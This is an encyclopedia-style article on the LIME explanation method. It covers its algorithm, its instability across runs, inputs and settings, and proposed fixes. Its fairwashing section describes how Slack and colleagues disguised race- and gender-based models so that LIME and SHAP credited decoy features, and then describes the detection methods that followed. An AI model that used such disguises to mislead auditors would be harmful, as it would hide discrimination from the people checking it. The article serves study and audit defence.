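# Critiques of LIME: unstable explanations, manipulation and the dispute over faithfulness

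## What does LIME do, and what did its authors claim for it?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and it became one of the most widely used methods of its kind. Critics have since shown that its explanations can change from one run to the next, and that the maker of a discriminatory model can design it so that LIME's explanations make it look fair. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should not rest on approximate explanations.

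LIME addresses a problem with black boxes, models whose workings people cannot follow because they are too complicated or their owners keep them secret. Developers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on data held back from training, which can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message header and has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, but this pattern would not hold elsewhere.

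One remedy is to use an interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this suitable for some fields but said that it reduces flexibility, accuracy or efficiency in others. A scoring system with five to ten features, for instance, is of little use for text. They proposed post-hoc explanation instead, in which a separate method explains a model's predictions after training.

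### How the method works

LIME relies on the idea that a simple model can imitate a complicated one in a small region, even if it can't do so everywhere. In O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a short article for practitioners, the three researchers illustrate this with a model that predicts flu. Three symptoms may explain the model's predictions well for patients who resemble the one in question, but badly for everyone else.

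LIME starts by dividing the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the superpixels (patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour) in an image. The model being explained may use different features, such as lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words, but the explanation refers only to the recognisable components.

LIME then makes perturbed samples, artificial inputs that differ from the original in some of these components. It deletes words at random or turns superpixels grey. For tabular data it draws new values, by default centred on the average of the training data rather than on the row being explained, according to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page. LIME sends each sample to the black box and records the output, usually the probability of one class. It needs no other access to the model, so it works with any model that accepts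 queries.

Samples close to the original count for more than distant ones. The weight of a sample z, when x is the original input, is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width, the setting that decides how quickly a sample loses weight as it gets further away. A sample at distance σ counts for about 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance for about 2%.

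Finally, LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near this one input. Write f for the black box, g for a candidate surrogate and z′ for the list of ones and zeros that records which components a sample keeps. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the samples and grows with the surrogate's errors, especially on samples close to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the 2016 paper, g is linear, so it has one weight per component, and Ω is infinite if more than K weights are nonzero. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K components with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. The user receives the K components with their weights, which are positive for components that count towards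 the class and negative for those that count against it. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a related method, a year after LIME. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. It averages how much each feature changes the prediction when it is added, over every possible order of adding the features.

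### A worked example

Suppose a black box scores the sentiment of short texts from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives "not good" 0.1, "good" 0.9, "not" 0.5 and an empty text 0.5. The word "not" doesn't change the score by itself, but it reverses the effect of "good". No sum of separate word weights can reproduce this pattern. To remove chance from the example, suppose also that LIME queries each of the four texts once and keeps both words. The surrogate also has an intercept, a constant that the software includes but the formula in the 2016 paper omits.

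If all four texts count equally, the two that contain "not" average 0.3 and the two without it average 0.7, so "not" gets a weight of −0.4. The texts with and without "good" both average 0.5, so "good" gets a weight of 0. The surrogate predicts 0.3 for "not good", where the model gives 0.1. In the model, "good" raises the score by 0.4 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.4 after "not". The surrogate averages these two effects to zero, so a reader would wrongly conclude that "good" has no effect on the model's score.

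As the kernel narrows, the empty text, which is furthest from the original, soon hardly counts, and the two texts with a single deletion determine the result. Deleting "not" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so the weight of "not" approaches −0.8. Deleting "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.5, so the weight of "good" approaches −0.4. The table also includes an intermediate case, which uses the number of deleted words as the squared distance. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

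| Kernel | Weight of "not" | Weight of "good" | Surrogate's score for "not good" (model: 0.1) | Surrogate's score for empty text (model: 0.5) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (equal weights) | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| σ = 1 | −0.58 | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Narrowing towards zero | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

Each row is the best linear fit for its own kernel, so whether "good" is irrelevant to the prediction or counts against it depends on the kernel width. The fit score cannot show which is correct, because it uses the same weights as the fit. It reaches 1 even in the row where the surrogate gives the empty text an impossible score of 1.3.

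The same thing happens with real models. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, plotted the weight of the word "came" in one explanation against the kernel width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and the software's default is 0.25. They knew of no principled way to choose the width. Making it as small as possible doesn't solve the problem. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, report that a width of 0.1 produced weights of zero throughout on a data set about wine. This is probably because the software adds a small penalty on large weights, which outweighs the fit to the samples once nearly all of them have lost their influence.

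### Stability, fidelity and faithfulness

Critics of LIME have at least three different complaints, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. Stability can mean that repeated runs on one input give the same explanation, or that similar inputs get similar explanations. A method can be stable in either sense without the other. The example above involves no random sampling, so it is stable from run to run, even though its result changes with the kernel width.

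Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. It is poor in the equal-weights case, where the two models' outputs for the text being explained are 0.3 and 0.1. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what the black box uses to make its prediction.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that what some researchers call robustness, others call stability or even fidelity. They treat fidelity and faithfulness as a single property, as the LIME paper largely does. The LIME paper requires an explanation to be "locally faithful", meaning that it should correspond to how the model behaves near the input.

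LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it would give the same explanations for a neural network that has learned how negation works and a lookup table that stores the four scores. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same steps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, and cites LIME as a precedent for that approach.

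Most of the dispute over LIME concerns which parts of the input the model relies on, a more modest question than what its internal steps are. Queries can provide evidence about this, so good fidelity counts in an explanation's favour. It is not proof, because a surrogate can match the model's outputs on the samples LIME drew and still credit the wrong feature. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a strict yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

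### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness directly by using models whose important features they already knew. Using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, they trained two simple classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, so that neither used more than 10 features for any one review. LIME then produced explanations of up to 10 words for the 400 test reviews in each set, and the researchers counted how many of the features used by the classifier appeared in each explanation. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. An alternative that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

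This is evidence of faithfulness, and the test would have caught an error like the zero for "good" in the example. But recall measures only whether the right words appear. An explanation could give them the wrong sign or size, or fill the remaining places with irrelevant words, and still have perfect recall. The researchers also tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation, so the result may not hold for the defaults. The test's main limitation is that both classifiers were simple enough to need no explanation. Nobody has a comparable list of the right features for the complicated models that LIME is meant for, and success on a model with 10 active features is weak evidence about one with thousands that interact.

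Other experiments tested whether explanations help people. In one, workers recruited online compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The original scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test data but 57.3% on a fresh collection of religious and atheist websites. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the websites. Most of the workers who saw explanations picked the version that did better on the websites, even though its test accuracy was lower.

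In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background. The researchers showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

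| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, though the researchers noted that the sample was small. No control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. More importantly, the explanations in this study were correct, and highlighting part of an image could reveal the fault. The study shows that trained people can use a good explanation to find a planted error, but it could not show how often LIME's explanations are good or whether the students would have noticed a bad one.

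### The authors' caveats and the robustness claim

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits in the 2016 paper. First, the chosen components cannot explain some model behaviour. For example, no list of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The phrase "not good" is a small example of this problem. They said one can estimate the surrogate's fit on the perturbed samples and show the estimate to the user. The software computes an R² score, but the LIME documentation describes the standard list output as only components and weights, so users have to look for the score separately.

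The same three researchers soon became more critical. In *Nothing Else Matters*, a paper from later in 2016, they wrote that even when a LIME explanation is locally faithful, it is hard to know how far the local region extends. They then developed a rival method that explains predictions with if-then rules. In *Anchors* (2018), they compared the two methods by asking 26 students to predict a model's answers to new cases, with the option to decline when unsure. After one LIME explanation, the share of correct predictions ranged from 57.5% to 98.1% across four tasks. The lowest figure came from a task involving questions about an image, in which students who had seen no explanation were right 61.5% of the time. Yet LIME raised the share of questions that students felt able to answer from 39.8% to 71.5%. The researchers were promoting their newer method, but they had no obvious motive to be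 unfair to their earlier one.

LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so two runs on the same input use different data and could produce different explanations. The 2016 paper calls the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" on the grounds that distant samples receive little weight, but it reports no experiment that reran LIME on the same input and compared the results. A kernel that discounts most of the samples also leaves fewer to average over, which weakens this argument. *OptiLIME* (2020) and other later works found that explanations became less stable between runs as the kernel narrowed.

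## Does LIME give the same explanation twice, and is it accurate?

A LIME explanation can change because of random variation between runs, a small change to the input, or a change of settings. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, groups several of these as a "stability issue", but they have different causes and remedies. Two explanations that disagree cannot both be right if the model and input are the same, but they may both be right if the input has changed.

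### Repeated runs on one input

In *S-LIME* (unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel et al.), Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested whether LIME repeats its explanations, which the 2016 paper had not done. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 features, then explained the prediction for one randomly chosen patient 100 times. Each run used 1,000 perturbed samples and selected five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and even their order varied.

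Random sampling makes LIME's explanations unstable, and Lasso makes them more so. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time picking the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the model's output that earlier choices have not accounted for. If two features are nearly tied, a slightly different set of samples can change which one Lasso picks, and that choice affects every later step. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the effect without a black box, using a quantity exactly equal to x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. With 1,000 samples, Lasso picked x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs.

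S-LIME tests at each step whether the leading feature would probably win again with fresh samples. If ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the correlations of the leader and the runner-up, it accepts the leader when

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2s²/n)

Here n is the number of samples, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and Z is the cut-off for the desired confidence (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 accounts for random variation in both the current samples and the hypothetical new ones. If the lead is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs and starts again. For example, if 1,000 samples give only 80% confidence, reaching 95% takes about 3,800. The user sets a maximum number of samples, because no number can separate two features that matter equally.

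The researchers measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67. The table gives averages over 20 runs per case. The sepsis model is a neural network that uses 600 features, made up of 25 measurements at each of 24 points in time.

| Data | Top feature: LIME | Top feature: S-LIME | Top five: LIME | Top five: S-LIME |
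|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one case | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer, 50 cases | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis, 50 cases | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME was much more stable on the average breast cancer case than on the single case the paper highlights. The sepsis results are more worrying, because even the top-ranked feature often differed between two runs. S-LIME's gains are large there, but it could use up to 100,000 samples (10,000 for breast cancer), while LIME always had 1,000. The comparison doesn't show how much LIME would have improved with as many samples.

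### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They proposed a measure based on Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast something can change. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, the measure is

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum is over inputs x′ close to x. It is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. No particular value counts as good, so the researchers used it to compare methods.

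They illustrated the problem with two classifiers on artificial data with two features. Explanations from LIME and SHAP hardly varied for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points. In another test, they added noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but some of LIME's explanations changed greatly.

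This variation may come from the model rather than from LIME. A linear model responds to each feature in the same way everywhere, so its explanations should stay the same. But a neural network may rely on different features at neighbouring points, and a faithful explanation then has to change too. This can happen even when the output hardly moves, because the model's sensitivity to its features can still change sharply. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults may need to see every erratic influence, whereas someone using the model to study what it predicts needs the features it uses consistently. But an explanation steadier than the model leaves out some of the model's behaviour, so a high L is not by itself evidence of unfaithfulness.

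Random sampling can also inflate the measure. Suppose two inputs are 0.01 apart and deserve identical explanations, but separate runs of LIME differ by 0.05. Then L is at least 5, purely by chance. Research on text met similar difficulties. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) reports that Sinha et al. (2021) found LIME's explanations unstable when they altered the text, but that their design may have underestimated LIME's stability. Burger et al. (2023) therefore examined how much LIME's text explanations vary through sampling alone. They also searched differently for harmful alterations, preferring to change words that LIME had ranked as unimportant.

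Some of the large differences between explanations of similar inputs do come from LIME itself. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature in tabular data into four bins with equal numbers of training examples. For each feature, the surrogate model uses only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the original input. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different ones. They suggested that this might account for some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw.

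Their formula for linear models makes the jump easy to calculate. With many samples, a feature's weight is its coefficient in the model times the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose the model's output rises by 1 for each unit of a feature, and the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10.

| Feature's value | Weight with four bins | Weight with five bins |
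|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.3 | 0 |
| 3 | +3.3 | +5 |
| 7 | +10 | +10 |

With four bins, the weight changes sign at zero, even though the feature affects the model the same way on both sides. The weights correctly show how the input's bin compares with the others, but they will mislead a user who reads them as the effect of a small change in the feature. Between 0 and 5, the explanation is perfectly stable, but the model's output rises by 5 while the surrogate's stays constant.

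### Bins and kernel width

The right-hand column of the table shows how much the number of bins can matter. With five bins, the feature disappears from the explanation for values near zero, although the model still relies on it just as much. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by running LIME on a linear model with 10 features, where changing from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero.

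The same two researchers had first studied a simplified version of LIME, with Gaussian samples and no penalty on complexity. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the black box is linear, the weight of feature j settles, as the number of samples grows, on

weight of feature j = aⱼ · Cⱼ

where aⱼ is the model's gradient for that feature, meaning how much its output changes per unit. This is good news for LIME, because features that the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But Cⱼ differs between features. In a test with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused features, the two features matter equally, yet their weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. Neither the size of the weights nor the ranking based on them was reliable.

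Cⱼ can also be zero. For each feature, the weighted samples form a bell curve centred between the training data's average and the input's own value, and a narrower kernel moves the centre closer to the input. If the centre lands exactly in the middle of the input's bin, the samples inside and outside the bin have the same average, so the surrogate gives the feature a weight of zero. In the example above, changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation and left the first.

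The surrogate's prediction also converges as the number of samples grows, but generally to a value different from the model's output. LIME can therefore give the same explanation on every run and still have poor fidelity at the input it is explaining.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extended the theory to LIME's default weights and to nonlinear models. With the default weights, the kernel width can no longer cancel out a feature of a linear model. But for nonlinear models, changing the width can reverse the sign of a feature's weight in the explanation, and the researchers saw this in a model trained on wine data. They recommended wide kernels and considered the default width satisfactory for tabular data.

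LIME has a different problem with models that divide the inputs into regions and give one output per region, such as decision trees. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on data with a single bump, so that its output was high in one small area and flat elsewhere. LIME gave a feature a large positive weight at points far from the bump because they shared a bin with it along that feature. Its default distance for tabular data counts how many features fall into different bins and ignores how far apart the values are, so remote samples can count as close. A small change to one of these points would not alter the tree's output, so the explanation is not local in any ordinary sense. The researchers expected the effect to be weaker with many features, because such alignments are then rarer. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also reports that LIME struggles to detect the locally important variables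 of a piecewise model.

### Two repairs: BayLIME and GLIME

BayLIME, which Xingyu Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses Bayesian statistics to combine the samples with prior information, such as an explanation from another method. In the simplest case, the result for one component is a weighted average:

weight = (λ · prior guess + n · estimate from samples) / (λ + n)

The larger λ is, the more the prior guess counts. The guess is the same in every run, so it makes the runs more alike, but it makes them more accurate only if it is good. Suppose the correct weight is 0.2, two runs of LIME give 0.1 and 0.3, and the prior guess is 0.5. If λ equals n, BayLIME gives 0.3 and 0.4. The gap between the runs has halved, but their average has moved from the correct 0.2 to 0.35.

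Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argued in *GLIME*, which changes how LIME draws samples, that LIME's explanations of images are unstable because most samples have almost no influence. For an image with 20 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.25, they calculated that a sample lacking one superpixel gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one lacking half of them gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one random sample in 50,000 lacks fewer than two superpixels. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit, so small chance differences decide the ranking. On 100 photographs, with 10 runs each, the top 20 superpixels from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. The surrogate's R² was close to zero.

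GLIME draws nearby samples more often and gives every sample equal weight, whereas LIME draws distant samples and then discounts them. One version, GLIME-Binomial, approaches LIME's explanation as the number of samples grows. Another, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of removing superpixels, so it explains the model's behaviour in a different neighbourhood. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

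Tan and colleagues also proved how many samples are enough for each method to come close to its final explanation. For d superpixels, the number for LIME includes a factor of 2⁸ᵈ that the number for GLIME-Binomial lacks. They concluded that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but the proof doesn't show that this many are necessary. For 20 superpixels, 2⁸ᵈ is about 10⁴⁸, yet only about a million different perturbed images exist, and querying the model once on each would give LIME's final explanation exactly. The evidence that GLIME stabilises sooner therefore comes from the experiment.

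The experiment also has a weakness. According to the published formula, GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At a kernel width σ of 0.25, it would remove any given superpixel from about one in nine million samples, so a set of 400 samples would almost always consist of identical copies of the original image. Runs would then agree because their samples contained no information about which superpixels matter. This objection doesn't apply to GLIME-Gauss or to much wider kernels.

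A simpler way to make LIME repeatable is to fix its random seed, the number that determines which samples it draws. Every run then gives the same explanation, with the same errors. The "not good" example involved no randomness, yet LIME could give "good" a weight of zero.

*ITL-LIME* (2025) tests whether LIME and several methods meant to stabilize it select the same features in repeated runs. In one setting, the Jaccard index was 0.87 for LIME, 0.99 for S-LIME and 1.00 for BayLIME. ITL-LIME and the older DLIME, which both use real examples instead of random samples, scored 1.00 in every setting. Because the scores measure only stability, even a perfect score does not show that a method is more accurate than the others.

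### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

On ordinary tabular data, LIME is fairly stable from run to run when it has enough samples and few features to choose from. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used it to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with 5,000 samples and all 12 features in every explanation. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.997 for SHAP. LIME's top three features were typically the same in both runs. But the median R² of its surrogates was only 0.545, so a typical surrogate left almost half of the weighted variation in the model's outputs unexplained. Checking only whether the top features stayed the same would not have revealed this.

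Finer differences in the ranking are less dependable. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four data sets to measure how far down the ranking the order of the features remained reliable. For random forests, SHAP's order stayed reliable further down the ranking than LIME's for every input in two data sets. In the other two, LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36% and 16% of inputs. The researchers cautioned that they measured one property and did not establish which method is better.

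Results for images look more stable than GLIME's experiment would suggest. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports 10 runs on each of 100 images, using the same superpixels every time. Agreement on the ranking of the top 10 superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that fill the removed areas with more realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723. These figures are not directly comparable with a Jaccard index of 0.4. The settings may also differ, since the LIME software normally uses cosine distance for images, which discounts samples far less than the distance in GLIME's calculation.

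LIME's explanations can still be unstable for long inputs. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes using LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With the default 5,000 samples, the explanations changed from run to run. The researchers needed about 50,000 samples for repeatable results, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on models that make predictions from sequences of events and reports that it was less stable on data sets with longer sequences. The correlation between sequence length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a tree-based model.

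LIME has further problems with language models that write open-ended text. Deleting individual tokens often leaves broken sentences unlike the model's normal input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) attributes noisy explanations to these broken inputs and removes whole sentences instead. For text classifiers, *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent replacements and reports more stable explanations than with random changes.

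The output can also vary, since a small change to a prompt may lead to a completely different answer. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) queries the original model only once, then uses a smaller, openly available model to estimate how probable that answer is after each change to the input. This removes the noise from repeated generation, but the explanation now depends on the smaller model's probabilities, so it is faithful to the original model only to the extent that both models respond to the changes in the same way.

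## Can a discriminatory model look fair to LIME?

LIME's explanations can be wrong because of sampling noise, bins or kernel width, but a model's owner can also make them wrong deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues disguised models whose predictions depended only on race or gender, so that the explanations pointed to harmless features. One of the five researchers, Sameer Singh, had also co-written the LIME paper. The method exploits LIME's reliance on a model's predictions for artificial inputs, which need not match its predictions for real ones.

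"Fairwashing" means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In the version that Aïvodji and colleagues described in 2019, the owner presents a separate, fair-looking model as an explanation of the unfair one, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). An auditor could avoid that trick by running LIME independently instead of relying on the owner's explanation, but Slack and colleagues showed that an unfair model can still look fair under LIME.

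### The experiment

Slack and colleagues imagined an owner who wants to use a biased model for decisions such as bail or credit, and regulators who can query the model and check it with LIME or SHAP. They used three data sets: COMPAS (6,172 Florida defendants and their risk of reoffending), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The original models used only race for the first two data sets and only gender for the third. The disguised versions were meant to make the same decisions about real cases, but lead LIME and SHAP to attribute those decisions to a decoy feature unrelated to the discrimination.

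| Held-out cases | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranked the decoy first (one decoy) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP did not rank race or gender first (one decoy) | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP did not rank race first (two decoys) | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Same decision as the original model, disguise for LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decision as the original model, disguise for SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

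In one COMPAS case, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. With two decoys, LIME ranked them in the top two places in nearly every case, and race came third about as often as any other feature. Changing the kernel width did not reveal the models' discrimination. But the researchers ran LIME without its usual bins, so the exact percentages may not hold for the default software.

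SHAP's explanations were harder to control. The amounts it assigns to the features must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. Disguising a model from SHAP also changed more of its decisions, leaving it to match the original in only 75% of cases. Models disguised for LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor who used both methods would have seen conflicting explanations.

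Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment, largely with the original code, and got nearly identical results.

### What follows for audits and for debugging

A reassuring LIME explanation is weak evidence of fairness if the model's owner had a reason to deceive and could expect an audit. The experiment doesn't show how often owners deceive auditors this way. It also has little bearing on a developer who uses LIME to debug a model that nobody designed to mislead.

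Artificial inputs can also cause problems with models that were not built to deceive. They may combine values that no real case has, such as an age of 19 and 30 years of employment, and training does not prepare a model to handle such cases sensibly. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, altered a diabetes data set so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model on it. LIME and SHAP still gave age some importance. The researchers count this as an error for anyone who wants to learn about diabetes. But the model may have used age anyway, in which case the explanations were faithful to the model.

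The disguise hides only the reasons for the model's decisions, not the decisions themselves. The original COMPAS model put every African-American defendant in one category and everyone else in the other, and the version disguised for LIME did the same for all the held-out cases. Anyone who compared its decisions by race on real records would have noticed the discrimination immediately. A model in which race changed only some decisions would be harder to catch this way, because the difference between groups would be smaller and could have other causes.

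### Detecting a disguised model

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for a mismatch between a model's answers to artificial inputs and its answers to similar real ones. The auditor first collects real records and queries the model on them. For any further input, the method finds the nearest of these records and calculates

score = d_other / (d_same + d_other)

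d_same is the input's typical distance to neighbours that received the same answer, and d_other is its typical distance to neighbours that received a different answer. If d_same is 1 and d_other is 3, the score is 0.75, which suggests a normal answer. If the two distances are swapped, the score is 0.25, and the answer looks out of place.

The auditor then scores a fresh set of real records and the artificial inputs that LIME makes from them. The final measure is roughly the average score of the real records minus that of the artificial inputs. A large gap suggests that the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. The table gives the results for Slack and colleagues' models, with two figures where there were one-decoy and two-decoy versions.

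| Data | LIME: undisguised | LIME: disguised | SHAP: undisguised | SHAP: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any cut-off from 0.00 to 0.12 detects every disguised model without a false alarm, but for LIME only a cut-off between 0.11 and 0.12 does. A cut-off of 0.10 would have flagged the undisguised COMPAS model, and one of 0.13 would have missed both disguised models on Communities and Crime. An auditor has to choose the cut-off without knowing which models are disguised, so the perfect record for LIME is less impressive than it sounds. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the difference to SHAP's more realistic samples. LIME's samples are so unlike real data that even an undisguised model's outputs on them look odd.

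The auditor can also use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial inputs with suspicious answers, drawing replacements and running LIME on the resulting set. On COMPAS, this brought race back to the top of the explanations. For the model with two decoys, a measure of how highly LIME ranked the features the model really used had fallen from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair returned it to 0.31.

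The method needs real records, which can be expensive to collect. It also needs many queries, and a sudden burst of them could alert the model's owner. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model whose disguise is active only some of the time, which they expected to be harder to detect.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value to combine the strengths of the two methods. In their COMPAS tests, the product still identified race under a wider range of disguises than either method alone. But they tested it only against models disguised for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledged that a fair test needs a model disguised for the combination. Multiplication also fails if a disguise reduces LIME's weight for race to 0, as in the COMPAS case above, because the product is then 0 whatever the SHAP value is.

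*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) avoids artificial inputs altogether. It tests an explanation by taking its top-ranked features and finding the real cases most similar in those features. If the features matter, the model's outputs for these cases should predict its output for the case being explained. The researchers recreated 10 disguised models and scored explanations that named either the protected feature or a decoy as the most important. The correct explanations scored at least 0.955 and the decoys at most 0.765. Of two older measures that work by altering inputs, one failed to score the correct explanation above the decoy for three of the 10 models, and the other failed for seven.

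*Rule of Thumb* uses a similar idea to produce explanations. It fits a simple model to existing inputs and outputs while hiding features at random, and measures how much each feature's value helps to predict the output. In each of 10 experiments with disguised models, it ranked race or gender first in more than 89% of cases, and in six of them it did so in every case. LIME and SHAP ranked either one first in at most 5% of cases in all but one comparison.

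These tests suit the new methods well. The disguise works mainly through artificial inputs, so it has little effect on a method that uses none. The protected feature was also easy to find because it determined all or most of the real decisions by itself. In practice, features are often correlated. If nearly everyone in one postcode is Black, the postcode will predict the decisions of a model that uses only race, and real records alone may not show which of the two the model uses. Artificial inputs can show this because they change one without the other. Methods that don't use them are therefore less able to identify what the model relies on.

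### Explanations between opponents

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader objection that doesn't depend on disguised models. It distinguishes cooperative settings, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that develops a tool for detecting skin cancer wants its explanations to help the doctors who use it, but a bank that has refused a loan has no incentive to give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

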